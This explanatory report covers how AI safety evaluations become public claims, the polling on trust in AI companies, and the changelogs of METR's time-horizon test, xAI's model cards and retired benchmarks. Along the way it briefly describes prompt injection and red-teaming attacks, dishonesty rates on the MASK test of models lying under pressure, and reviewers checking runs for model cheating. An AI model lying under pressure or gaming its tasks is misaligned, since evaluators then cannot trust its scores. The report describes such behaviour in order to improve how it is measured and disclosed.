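# Publishing the version history, retirement and limits of AI safety evaluations, and whether it changes public trust

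## How safety test results become public claims, and how far the public believes them

A safety evaluation is a test used to support a claim about what harm an AI system could do, or how well its safeguards work. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators might ask a model questions about dangerous pathogens and count the correct answers. They might also pay people to coax the model into writing something its developer trained it to refuse, a practice called red-teaming. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

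Developers run most of the safety tests on their own models. They also hire outside firms, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release. Academic groups write many of the benchmarks that these testers use. So the company making a safety claim has usually also chosen the tests, run them and decided which results to publish, though laws in some places now require the largest developers to publish certain information.

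### From a score to a release

Safety test results reach the public mainly through a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model (some developers call it a model card). *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traced how scores became published claims in several of these cards. A raw score means little until someone compares it with a reference point, such as human performance or an earlier model. The developer then applies a threshold, a rule in a written policy that ties a level of capability to a required precaution. Above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and may repeat the test with them switched on. Finally, people inside the company judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the card reports their judgement with some of the evidence for it.

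AI companies use judgment, not just test scores, to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, staff compile the test results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the decision is based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance exactly which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

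Test results also depend on whether the model was tested alone or with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The card gives the attackers' success rate with and without safeguards. A reader who saw only the rate with safeguards might credit the model with safety that comes from the filters around it.

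OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reports, for example, how far the model could shift people's opinions through text and voice, compared with articles and audio produced by humans. OpenAI had set its risk thresholds beforehand. Voice was rated low risk, while text "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium. The scorecard at the head of the section summarized these results as "Persuasion Score: Medium". OpenAI's rules at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or below, so the rating did not prevent GPT-4o's release.

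Samadi expects the category to reach more people than the qualification, which seems right because few people who hear "medium" will also hear "marginally" or learn that the voice result was low. In this case the short version made the model sound slightly worse than the tests did, but it could as easily have made it sound better. Samadi accepts that a public document has to leave out detail, and asks only that a reader be able to reconstruct the main steps from the task to the final judgement.

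The OpenAI framework that Samadi describes in 2026 tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. The GPT-4o card still lists the medium rating for persuasion, so anyone reading it today needs a record of what changed, and why, to know how much weight to give that rating.

### Trust, and whether it is deserved

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is deserved. A developer can have either one without the other. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the evidence is good and low where the evidence is poor.

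Suppose two developers each announce that their model cannot help a novice build a weapon. One spent months letting outside experts try to extract dangerous help, while the other ran a short multiple-choice quiz. If an attractive disclosure page raises public trust in both by ten points, average trust goes up, but people are more exposed to the second developer's mistakes, and the first gains no advantage from its extra work. If the page instead raised trust in the first developer by ten points and lowered trust in the second by ten, the average would stay the same, but the public would be better off.

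Raising trust is a good aim only where the claims deserve it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites Busuioc and Maggetti (2026), who likewise reject maximum trust as an unqualified goal of governance and argue for calibrated trust based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. A company that publishes a correction to a broken test should therefore expect some people to trust its earlier claims less, and they would be right to. A fall in its trust ratings after such a correction would not show that the disclosure had failed.

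Blanket distrust is also a calibration error. If the public disbelieves every developer equally, careful testing does not earn a developer more trust, and developers lose one reason to do it. Opinion polls cannot measure how common this distrust is, because their questions are about companies in general and do not vary the quality of the evidence behind a claim.

### How much trust there is

Polls on "trust in AI" measure several different things. Flanders and Nungsari point out that trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies, trust in regulators and trust in scientific experts are distinct. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, but that result is about the technology and is weak evidence of whether people believe the firms that test it.

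The largest survey of public trust in AI companies was commissioned by one of them, Anthropic (2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI companies, but this result does not make them look good.

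Polls that worded the question differently also found low trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Three percent said a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly.

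Government does not do much better, at least in the United States. In that same Pew survey 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the results of a poll of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, carried out from 24 to 28 September. Asked which party they trusted to do a better job of handling AI, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. The same poll found 64% who think AI is developing too quickly. (The published figures concern politicians and policy, and include none on trust in developers.)

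Trust varies widely between countries, so the American figures should not be generalized. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, draws on a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, which the polling firm Ipsos ran in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%.

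All of this concerns trust in institutions, and a person can distrust a company's judgement while believing the numbers it publishes. The closest survey question to whether people believe a safety claim appears in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling firm Verasight. Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults in June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over whether a new model was safe, and asked which of the two they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The last figure may be the most informative, because it means a majority had not decided whom to believe, which is different from having decided against the company.

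### Is there trust to rebuild?

People who speak of "rebuilding" trust in AI companies assume that the public once trusted them. Testing that assumption requires questions repeated in the same words over several years. The longest useful series in the United States comes from Bentley University and Gallup, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest round. Ipsos has asked a related question internationally in the survey included in the AI Index, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has published two rounds of results for several more questions.

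| Question | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (US) | Gallup | Below 27% in 2023 and 2024; 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Trust companies that use AI to protect my personal data (international) | Stanford HAI | About 50% in 2023; 47% in 2024 | 48% in 2025 |
| Businesses are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI (US) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 13% in April 2025 | 12% in March 2026 |
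| AI development is led by people or organisations that represent my interests (US) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 5% in April 2025 | 5% in March 2026 |

In the Gallup series, trust started low, rose for two years and then lost part of that gain. Trust in the Ipsos series is close to flat, and small changes in it mean little because the set of countries has changed from year to year. Trust did not start high and then collapse in any of these series.

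On the Quinnipiac question about interests, the share who felt represented by AI's leaders stayed at 5%, while the share who said those leaders do not represent them rose from 37% to 47% and "don't know enough" fell from 54% to 46%. This looks more like undecided people forming an unfavourable view than like people losing earlier confidence, though we cannot tell from two separate samples which individuals changed their answers.

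Trust among the public as a whole is still more accurately described as building, though some evidence points the other way. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, Gallup found that the share with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a single year, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Unease about AI itself has also grown over a longer period. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and more than half were in 2026.

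The strength of this conclusion depends on which companies the poll questions cover. Gallup and Ipsos ask about businesses that use AI, a group that includes banks and shops as well as the few companies that build the leading models. Quinnipiac's question about who leads AI development is more specific to those companies, but its two rounds are only eleven months apart.

### Wanting disclosure and being reassured by it

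Americans are nearly unanimous that developers should publish their safety results. In the June survey, Verasight asked about a rule that would make AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems. Fifty-five percent strongly supported it and another 34% supported it, or 89% in all. Review by independent third parties before deployment also got 89%. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026), on the same survey, puts support for disclosure at 90% among Democrats and 88% among Republicans. (Verasight's data page dates the fieldwork to 18–19 June and its report to 18–29 June.)

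The question's format partly explains why that figure is so high. Verasight's published results for the disclosure question list four answers, two for and two against, which add up to 100%, so nobody appears as unsure. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, did count unsure respondents, and found 71% for mandatory safety testing before release and 13% against. It polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through online opt-in panels. Support for federal oversight in the poll ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, but these described different proposals, so the range doesn't cleanly measure the effect of wording. Still, a majority favours safety requirements even when the question mentions a drawback, with 86% telling the Quinnipiac University Poll in September that companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows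 down AI development".

None of this is evidence that disclosure would raise trust. People can want to see a company's test results because they do not believe the company. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies propose are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they are designed mainly to protect the public. Published results might reassure some of those sceptics, but others might see them as more public relations or find new reasons to worry.

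Anthropic's survey offers weak evidence that demand for oversight is partly separate from distrust. About 6% of its respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, but 74% of them wanted government involved in AI, compared with 71% overall. If demand for oversight came only from distrust, this more trusting group should have wanted less of it. The comparison is loose because heavy users are also younger, more often male and more often graduates, and because government involvement is broader than disclosure.

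Developers were publishing system cards throughout the period in which these polls found low trust, but probably few respondents had ever opened one, so the polls provide almost no evidence of how reading one affects trust. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that shows a disclosure to one randomly chosen group, withholds it from another, and compares how far each group then relies on the claim.

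## Recording every change to an evaluation

A disclosure used in such an experiment needs to identify the test behind each result. The test's name is not enough, because evaluators keep revising their tests, usually without renaming them. Readers also need the version, meaning one exact state of the test, and a changelog, a dated public list of what changed between versions and why.

### What can change under one name

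The most obvious changes are to the tasks, as when evaluators add questions, drop broken ones or reword confusing ones. The answer key can also change, even if the questions stay the same, when someone finds that a listed answer is wrong. The scoring rule can change too, for instance if partly right answers start to earn credit. In many tests a second language model grades the answers, and replacing it with a stricter one will produce more failures from the same transcripts.

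The scaffold is the software, prompts and tools through which a model attempts the tasks, and a poor one can make the model look less capable than it is. The number of attempts matters when one success in several counts as a pass. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. The statistical method that turns passes and failures into a headline figure also matters, because a new method can change the figure even when the model's answers stay the same.

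Most of these changes are improvements, and repairing a faulty task is worth the loss of continuity with earlier scores. The changes become a problem when someone compares an old score with a new one and attributes the gap to a difference between the models.

### What an entry should contain

A usable changelog entry gives the version, the date, the change, the reason for it and the effect on earlier scores. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) nearly meets this standard. In this note, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, announced a new version of its best-known test.

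| Field | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, replacing 1.0 |
| Date | 29 January 2026 |
| Change | Added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53; moved to different test software |
| Reason | Too few long tasks; some tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes |
| Effect on earlier scores | Old and new estimates side by side for models that took both versions |

An evaluator should also print the version number beside every score, because people copy scores into slides and articles and leave the changelog behind.

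### The linking run

Filling in the last field can take work, but some changes need no new run. If the evaluator has kept the models' answers, it can apply a corrected answer key, scoring rule or formula to them and publish both totals. A change to the tasks or the scaffold requires a linking run, in which the evaluator runs the same model on the old and new versions, because the model hasn't been run on the new version before.

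1. Choose several models that are still available, from weak to strong. A revision can push weak and strong models in opposite directions, so one model can't stand in for the rest.
2. Hold everything else still, including the exact snapshot of the model, its settings and the number of attempts.
3. Run each model on both versions. If the tasks and the software have both changed, also run the old tasks on the new software, to find out how much each change contributed.
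4. Where the versions share tasks, compare the scores task by task. Some tasks are much harder than others, and pairing them keeps that variation from swamping a small effect.
5. Publish both scores for each model, with their uncertainty, and list the models that nobody ran again.

### How the time horizon works

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the 50% time horizon as the human task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It uses an estimate where it has no reliable timing. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

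Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures. In simplified form the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. Each model has its own h and β, the values that make its observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

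Suppose a model has an h of 120 minutes and a β of 1. The curve then predicts a two-in-three chance of success on a one-hour task and a one-in-three chance on a four-hour task. The predicted chance is 80% on a 30-minute task. If β were 2, the curve would be steeper and the predicted chance would be 80% on a 60-minute task, but the 50% horizon would still be 120 minutes.

Many of the tasks come in families of close variants. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve. A model's horizon always depends on which tasks are in the pool.

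### What version 1.1 did to the scores

In version 1.1, METR increased the pool from 170 tasks to 228. It altered 53 tasks, changing the definition of 27, the human completion time of 13, and both for another 13. Only 102 of the 228 tasks carried over unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

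These are the horizons, in minutes, of seven models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor would turn the old estimates into the new ones. METR points out that the new estimates mostly fall inside the old confidence intervals, but explains that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share many tasks, so their estimates should differ by less than the intervals allow.

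The trend line got steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. For models since 2023, the doubling time went from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and describes the result as a slight change in the quantity it is estimating.

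Readers can easily mistake a change like that for news about AI. One reader's post, *METR Time Horizons*, said that models were now improving about tenfold a year on the test, and that the most relevant news in the update was how much the estimated rate of progress had risen. But version 1.0, which didn't have the new tasks, already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, or about tenfold a year. Version 1.1 gives 89 days for the same period, or about 17-fold a year, and the increase comes from a revised test and a somewhat different set of models.

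### Separating the tasks from the software

METR changed its software in the same release, from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran extra tests to find out how much of the movement came from the switch. Three models went through all four combinations, with these horizons in minutes:

| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
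|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

Moving to Inspect reduced o3's time horizon by 17% on the old tasks but increased it by 3% on the new ones. An evaluator who had tested the change on only one set of tasks would have published a misleading figure for the effect of the software.

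In the task-by-task comparison on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, a larger change than o3's, but the difference in its task scores was not statistically significant. A horizon can therefore change by a third between runs without providing much evidence about the software's effect. METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise account for most of the changes in version 1.1, and the software for a relatively small share.

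### Comparing across versions

Comparing one model's score on version 1.0 with another's on version 1.1 can give a ratio that is wrong for both versions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 have scores on both. GPT-5's horizon is 1.6 times Opus 4's on version 1.0 and 2.1 times on version 1.1. Dividing GPT-5's version 1.1 score by Opus 4's version 1.0 score gives 2.5, and the opposite mix gives 1.4.

Mixing scores from different versions can also reverse a ranking. The January release had a new score of 214 minutes for GPT-5 but only the version 1.0 score, 173 minutes, for its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anyone who compared the latest score for each would have concluded that the successor was weaker. On version 1.0, which was run on both models, the successor scored 173 minutes and GPT-5 scored 138.

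### Models that nobody can run again

Gaps like that one were common, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 version 1.0 scores. Some of the other models were no longer available to the public. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Others had been so far behind the leading models at release that new scores would hardly have affected the trend.

Once a developer withdraws a model completely, outsiders can no longer run it on new versions of a test, so its scores remain those from the old version. Before GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview were withdrawn, METR ran them on the new tasks but with the old software, so their estimates mix the two versions.

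It used the version 1.0 figures for the three oldest models in the version 1.1 trend. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days. The two results agree partly because both trends include the same three points, whose position at the far end of the line gives them a large effect on its slope.

When a developer announces a withdrawal date for a model, evaluators can limit the damage by immediately running the model on any version of the evaluation still in preparation. Developers could help by letting evaluators use the model for longer than the public can.

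### A mistake in the statistics

The entry for 3 March 2026 in METR's update list reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Regularization is a standard way of discouraging extreme values when fitting a curve. METR's code had been subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve a little shallower than the data supported.

The effect was largest for the strongest models. They pass almost every task in the pool, which leaves few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50%, and a shallower curve crosses later. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had made the horizons of weak models slightly too short, so it had probably also made the trend look a little too steep.

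This correction needed no linking run because METR had the old results on file and could refit every model, including those no longer available. But METR did not change the version number. In August 2026 the results page still listed the current version as 1.1, so scores from February and April have the same label but come from different formulas. The January figures in the tables above all predate the fix.

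The update list has other gaps. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in it twice, in November 2025 and again on 3 February 2026, presumably because METR had by then measured it on the new version, but the second entry gives no reason. In March, METR said it usually runs eight attempts per task, but the results page lists six, and no entry records a change. The page's explanatory text also gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to its version 1.0 score and more than an hour below its January score on version 1.1. METR has one of the better public records among evaluators and still left an old number on its own page, so journalists will probably repeat old numbers too.

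The 20% correction was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but the mistake had pushed the estimates for all the strongest models in the same direction, so averaging over more of them would not have removed it. Two days after the fix, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

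Other choices of method can change the figure further. METR tried a range of reasonable curves and found that they lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. It also recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had in fact failed a few, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the curve shallower, and without them it could drop more steeply. A reader who sees only the headline figure could not guess that a perfect record on easy tasks would reduce it.

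Outsiders can check such choices because METR publishes its analysis code and data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve. In this analysis, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

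*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looks at the human timings instead. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is therefore more robust than any individual horizon, as long as the tasks stay the same. Version 1.1 changed the tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 21% shorter.

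### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the tasks in the pool were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The next big revision came on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

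The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. This is a bigger change than any in version 1.1, because a person's judgement has replaced an automatic check. To compare such results across versions, an evaluator would also have to show that its graders had kept the same standard, for example by having them mark some old answers again.

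The Newsroom America article also shows how reports can confuse one version with another. It gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. METR published a figure of about seven months in March 2025, and four months is close to the 131 days it reported in version 1.1 for models since 2023.

### Set-ups that change between launches

METR's record covers one test that the group maintains over years, whereas a developer's system card covers dozens of tests at a single launch. The set-up of those tests can change before the next launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August, includes a test of whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests, with thousands of prompts in six languages. The proportion Grok 4 answered was 0.00, rounded to two decimal places. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported the same score in September.

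xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that a mistake in the settings had limited the company's earlier tests to English prompts. It reported "true multilingual results" for the new model of 7% with reasoning and 5% without, and warned that these were "not directly comparable" with previous results.

That was a useful correction, since outsiders had little chance of finding the error. But it left out the effect on earlier scores, so a reader can't tell whether Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4 at refusing or was tested on harder prompts. xAI could have settled most of this with little extra work by separately reporting Grok 4.1's score on the English prompts, which were already part of the full set.

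xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports a score of 0.00 on the refusal test "from the Grok 4 model card" and does not mention the earlier error or its correction. Someone who reads only those two cards will see a score of zero in each and assume the scores mean the same thing.

The changes to xAI's honesty test, MASK, had a bigger effect on the numbers. MASK measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

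| Model | Card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | "Modified version" of MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

In the April card, xAI listed Grok 4's 43% beside the new model's 27% and called the new model "significantly more honest". The 43% matches the figure from the original test, and xAI did not explain in the card whether it ran Grok 4 again on the modified one. By July the company was using a scoring rule that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The new rule may well be better, but without an older model's score under it, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the model rather than the rule.

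A change like this can also affect whether a company deploys a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a rule from the company's August 2025 framework that allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate on MASK was below 50%. Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. If a policy names a test but not a version, a change to what the test counts as a lie can make the rule easier to meet without altering the policy's text.

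Comparisons with rival models have the same weakness. The first edition of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, dated 14 July 2026, gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. It listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, with a footnote explaining that Claude had refused to take part. xAI had switched off its own model's safeguards and compared it with a competitor whose safeguards were on.

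Six days later, xAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) replaced Opus 4.8's score of zero with 78.1%, the figure reported by Opus 4.8's developer. The new score is far more informative, but the revision has no changelog, so its readers wouldn't know that the score had changed.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) does have one. The entry for 17 August lists new results, a test that moved to a harder set of tasks, and corrections to four others, including the self-harm test and MASK. It doesn't give the old values or the reasons, so a reader would have to find the original edition to learn whether the corrections made the model look safer or more dangerous.

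Some figures also changed between the July and August cards without an entry. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5's score rose from 73.7% to 81.8% and Grok 4.5's fell from 80.4% to 79.0%. Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, which is higher than Grok 4.5's August score but lower than its July score.

Grok 4.5's reported score on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, rose from 38.4% in July to 85.3% in August. The July scores for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 match their scores on an unrelated test in the same card, so they look like copying errors. The August changelog has only "Added new DeepSearchQA results", and readers should not have to compare tables to work out the rest.

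xAI once came close to a linking run, when it reported scores on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of a coding benchmark called DeepSWE side by side. Grok 4.5 fell from 62% to 53%, while the three other models with scores on both versions each gained 3 or 4 points. But the scaffold also changed, from each developer's own software in version 1.0 to the same software for every model in version 1.1. Grok's score may have fallen because the new tasks were harder for it or because it no longer ran in xAI's software, and telling these apart would take an extra run like METR's.

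### What shared test software records

Evaluators who use shared software have less to record. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework, so an evaluator can cite the exact release they used and others can run the same code. Each test also has its own code, including prompts and scoring, which needs a separate identifier because it can change while the framework stays the same.

The identifiers help only if people publish them. xAI named Inspect as the software behind Grok 4's score of 0.43 on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, but didn't give the version. Its model cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 report CyBench scores of 0.39 and 0.53 but don't name any software.

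Even a full set of software version numbers would leave out much of what people do when they run an evaluation. METR first tries each new model on a small practice set, then picks a scaffold for it and makes adjustments to deal with spurious failures. After the main run, reviewers look for signs of cheating, check that the model had a large enough token budget, and re-score some attempts. Each of these decisions can change a result, but none appears in Inspect's version number. That number also doesn't cover the content of private tasks, which make up about 85% of METR's pool, so the evaluator has to assign its own version numbers to the task set and log its decisions for each model.

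## Retiring a benchmark and giving the reasons

A changelog is enough while a test is still worth repairing. After that, the people responsible for the test should retire it, which means publicly deciding to stop using all or part of it for current models. Often, developers just stop reporting scores on it instead. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, an old test of general knowledge. Several leading models had already passed 90% on it, so it had probably become too easy to be useful. But a developer may also drop a test to save money or make its model look better, and readers can't tell the reason from a missing score.

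### Grounds for retirement

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven grounds for retiring a benchmark.

| Ground | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so near the ceiling that further gains carry little information |
| Contamination | Models have memorized test material that was in their training data |
| Statistical bias | The mix of cases rewards a lazy strategy, such as calling everything harmless when most of it is |
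| Annotation errors | Too many of the listed answers are wrong |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, like unscrambling words as a test of reasoning |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies in a way that no longer fits real use, like asking for one fact from a long text when users need several |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed since someone wrote them |

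They set no numerical limits for any of these. They want precedents to build up over time, as in case law, which is sensible in a young field but means that two honest evaluators can disagree about the same test. An average can also hide a bad section. In an audit of MMLU that they cite, 6.49% of all questions had errors, but 57% of the virology questions checked did. Anyone who borrowed the virology questions to test for dangerous knowledge would have had a bad test, even though the benchmark as a whole looked mostly sound.

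Saturation is easier to measure. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Its saturation index compares the spread of the top scores with their uncertainty. In slides on the study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) reported high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, and found that keeping the questions private did not prevent it. The slides distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which models' scores cluster well below the maximum until a breakthrough raises them.

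### What a retirement report contains

An evaluator can retire only part of a benchmark. If some answers are wrong or some questions have leaked, the evaluator can fix or remove them and publish the rest as a new version, as METR did when it removed 15 tasks from its time-horizon test. If the benchmark's overall task is obsolete or it relies on a false assumption, the problem usually spoils the whole benchmark.

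San Joaquin and colleagues divide the work into assessment, reporting and notification. Assessment should happen regularly, and includes tracking scores, reading published criticism and asking the people who use the test. The evaluator then publishes a report containing:

- the benchmark, its version and the parts affected
- whether the retirement is full or partial, and the evidence for it
- a timeline
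- a replacement, if one exists
- instructions for interpreting results that are already in circulation
- who may still use the old test, for example for research or a legal investigation
- who made the decision, and how to contact them

Maintainers should announce a benchmark's retirement through the channels they used to announce its release, and visibly mark the old version, much as journals mark retracted articles. They should directly notify people who rely on the test for something critical.

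Outsiders sometimes have to retire a benchmark because its creators have abandoned it or don't want to give it up. An outsider's report should also let the creators appeal, with a deadline for an answer and the option of a partial retirement instead. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a government safety institute urgently retires a university group's test of whether models can help synthesize controlled chemicals. The group appeals, the institute explains what data the test lacks, and the group produces an upgraded version. The institute then directs readers to that version.

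San Joaquin and colleagues also want governments and industry bodies to keep official lists of retired benchmarks. They suggest that the EU's AI Office start with tests of safety-critical abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards within a set time after a benchmark is listed. They also propose discouraging the use of listed benchmarks as a compliance requirement. That could do harm if it applied to every model, because a test of dangerous abilities that is too easy for the leading models can still provide reassurance about a small model that fails it. Their recommendation that each list be specific to a context would allow such a test to stay in use for small models.

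Much of this comes from a 2022 framework for retiring datasets by Luccioni and colleagues, as San Joaquin and colleagues acknowledge. According to *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), the earlier framework already included the reasons, the timeline, the appeal, the rules for later access, and a check in which authors confirm that their new papers don't use a retired version. Such a check is needed because, as *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports, researchers often keep using datasets after their retirement, even in peer-reviewed papers. San Joaquin and colleagues add partial retirement, grounds specific to benchmarks, and a larger role for governments.

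*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) makes retirement the last of five stages in a benchmark's life. At that stage, the benchmark's creators should tell users about the retirement plan, archive the data, code and documentation, and mark the benchmark as retired. The study scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, but none covers retirement, because nobody can assess the retirement of a benchmark that is still in use. It could still have scored whether each benchmark had a retirement plan, which San Joaquin and colleagues recommend writing at the start.

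### SWE-bench Verified: 59% of what?

The best-documented retirement so far is of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers filter the tasks in the original SWE-bench down to 500 good ones. Each task comes from a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code and has to write a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting coding ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what precautions a model needs, so a fault in the benchmark could affect a safety decision.

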